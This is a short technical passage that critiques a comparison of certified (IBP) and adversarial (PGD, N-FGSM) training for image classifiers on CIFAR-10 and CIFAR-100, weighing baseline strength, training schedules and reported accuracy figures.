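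Certified training's small lead at 8/255 in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results may come from a weak adversarial baseline. Their adversarial network reached only 30.2% at that radius, while single-step N-FGSM reached 37.76% on CNN-7. They trained for 150 epochs with attacks, 160 with Fast-IBP and 2,000 with ordinary IBP, and the optimisers also differed. In the long-schedule experiment, PGD-10 beat pure IBP by almost 11 points at 8/255, which is stronger support for their general conclusion than their own results at that radius.

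That IBP network could have been stronger, because CTBench's IBP network reached 35.28% verified accuracy on the same architecture, six points above the 29.02% here. Even CTBench's figure leaves IBP behind PGD-10 at 8/255. At 24/255, better training might have widened IBP's lead over PGD-10.

The favourable results depend on network depth and dataset. IBP beat ten-step PGD only on CIFAR-10, with CNN-7 and the long schedule, at radii where every network misclassifies more than three-quarters of attacked images. Pure IBP training was not possible on PreActResNet18 with the short schedule. On CIFAR-100, multi-step attacks produced the more robust networks, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues would have predicted.
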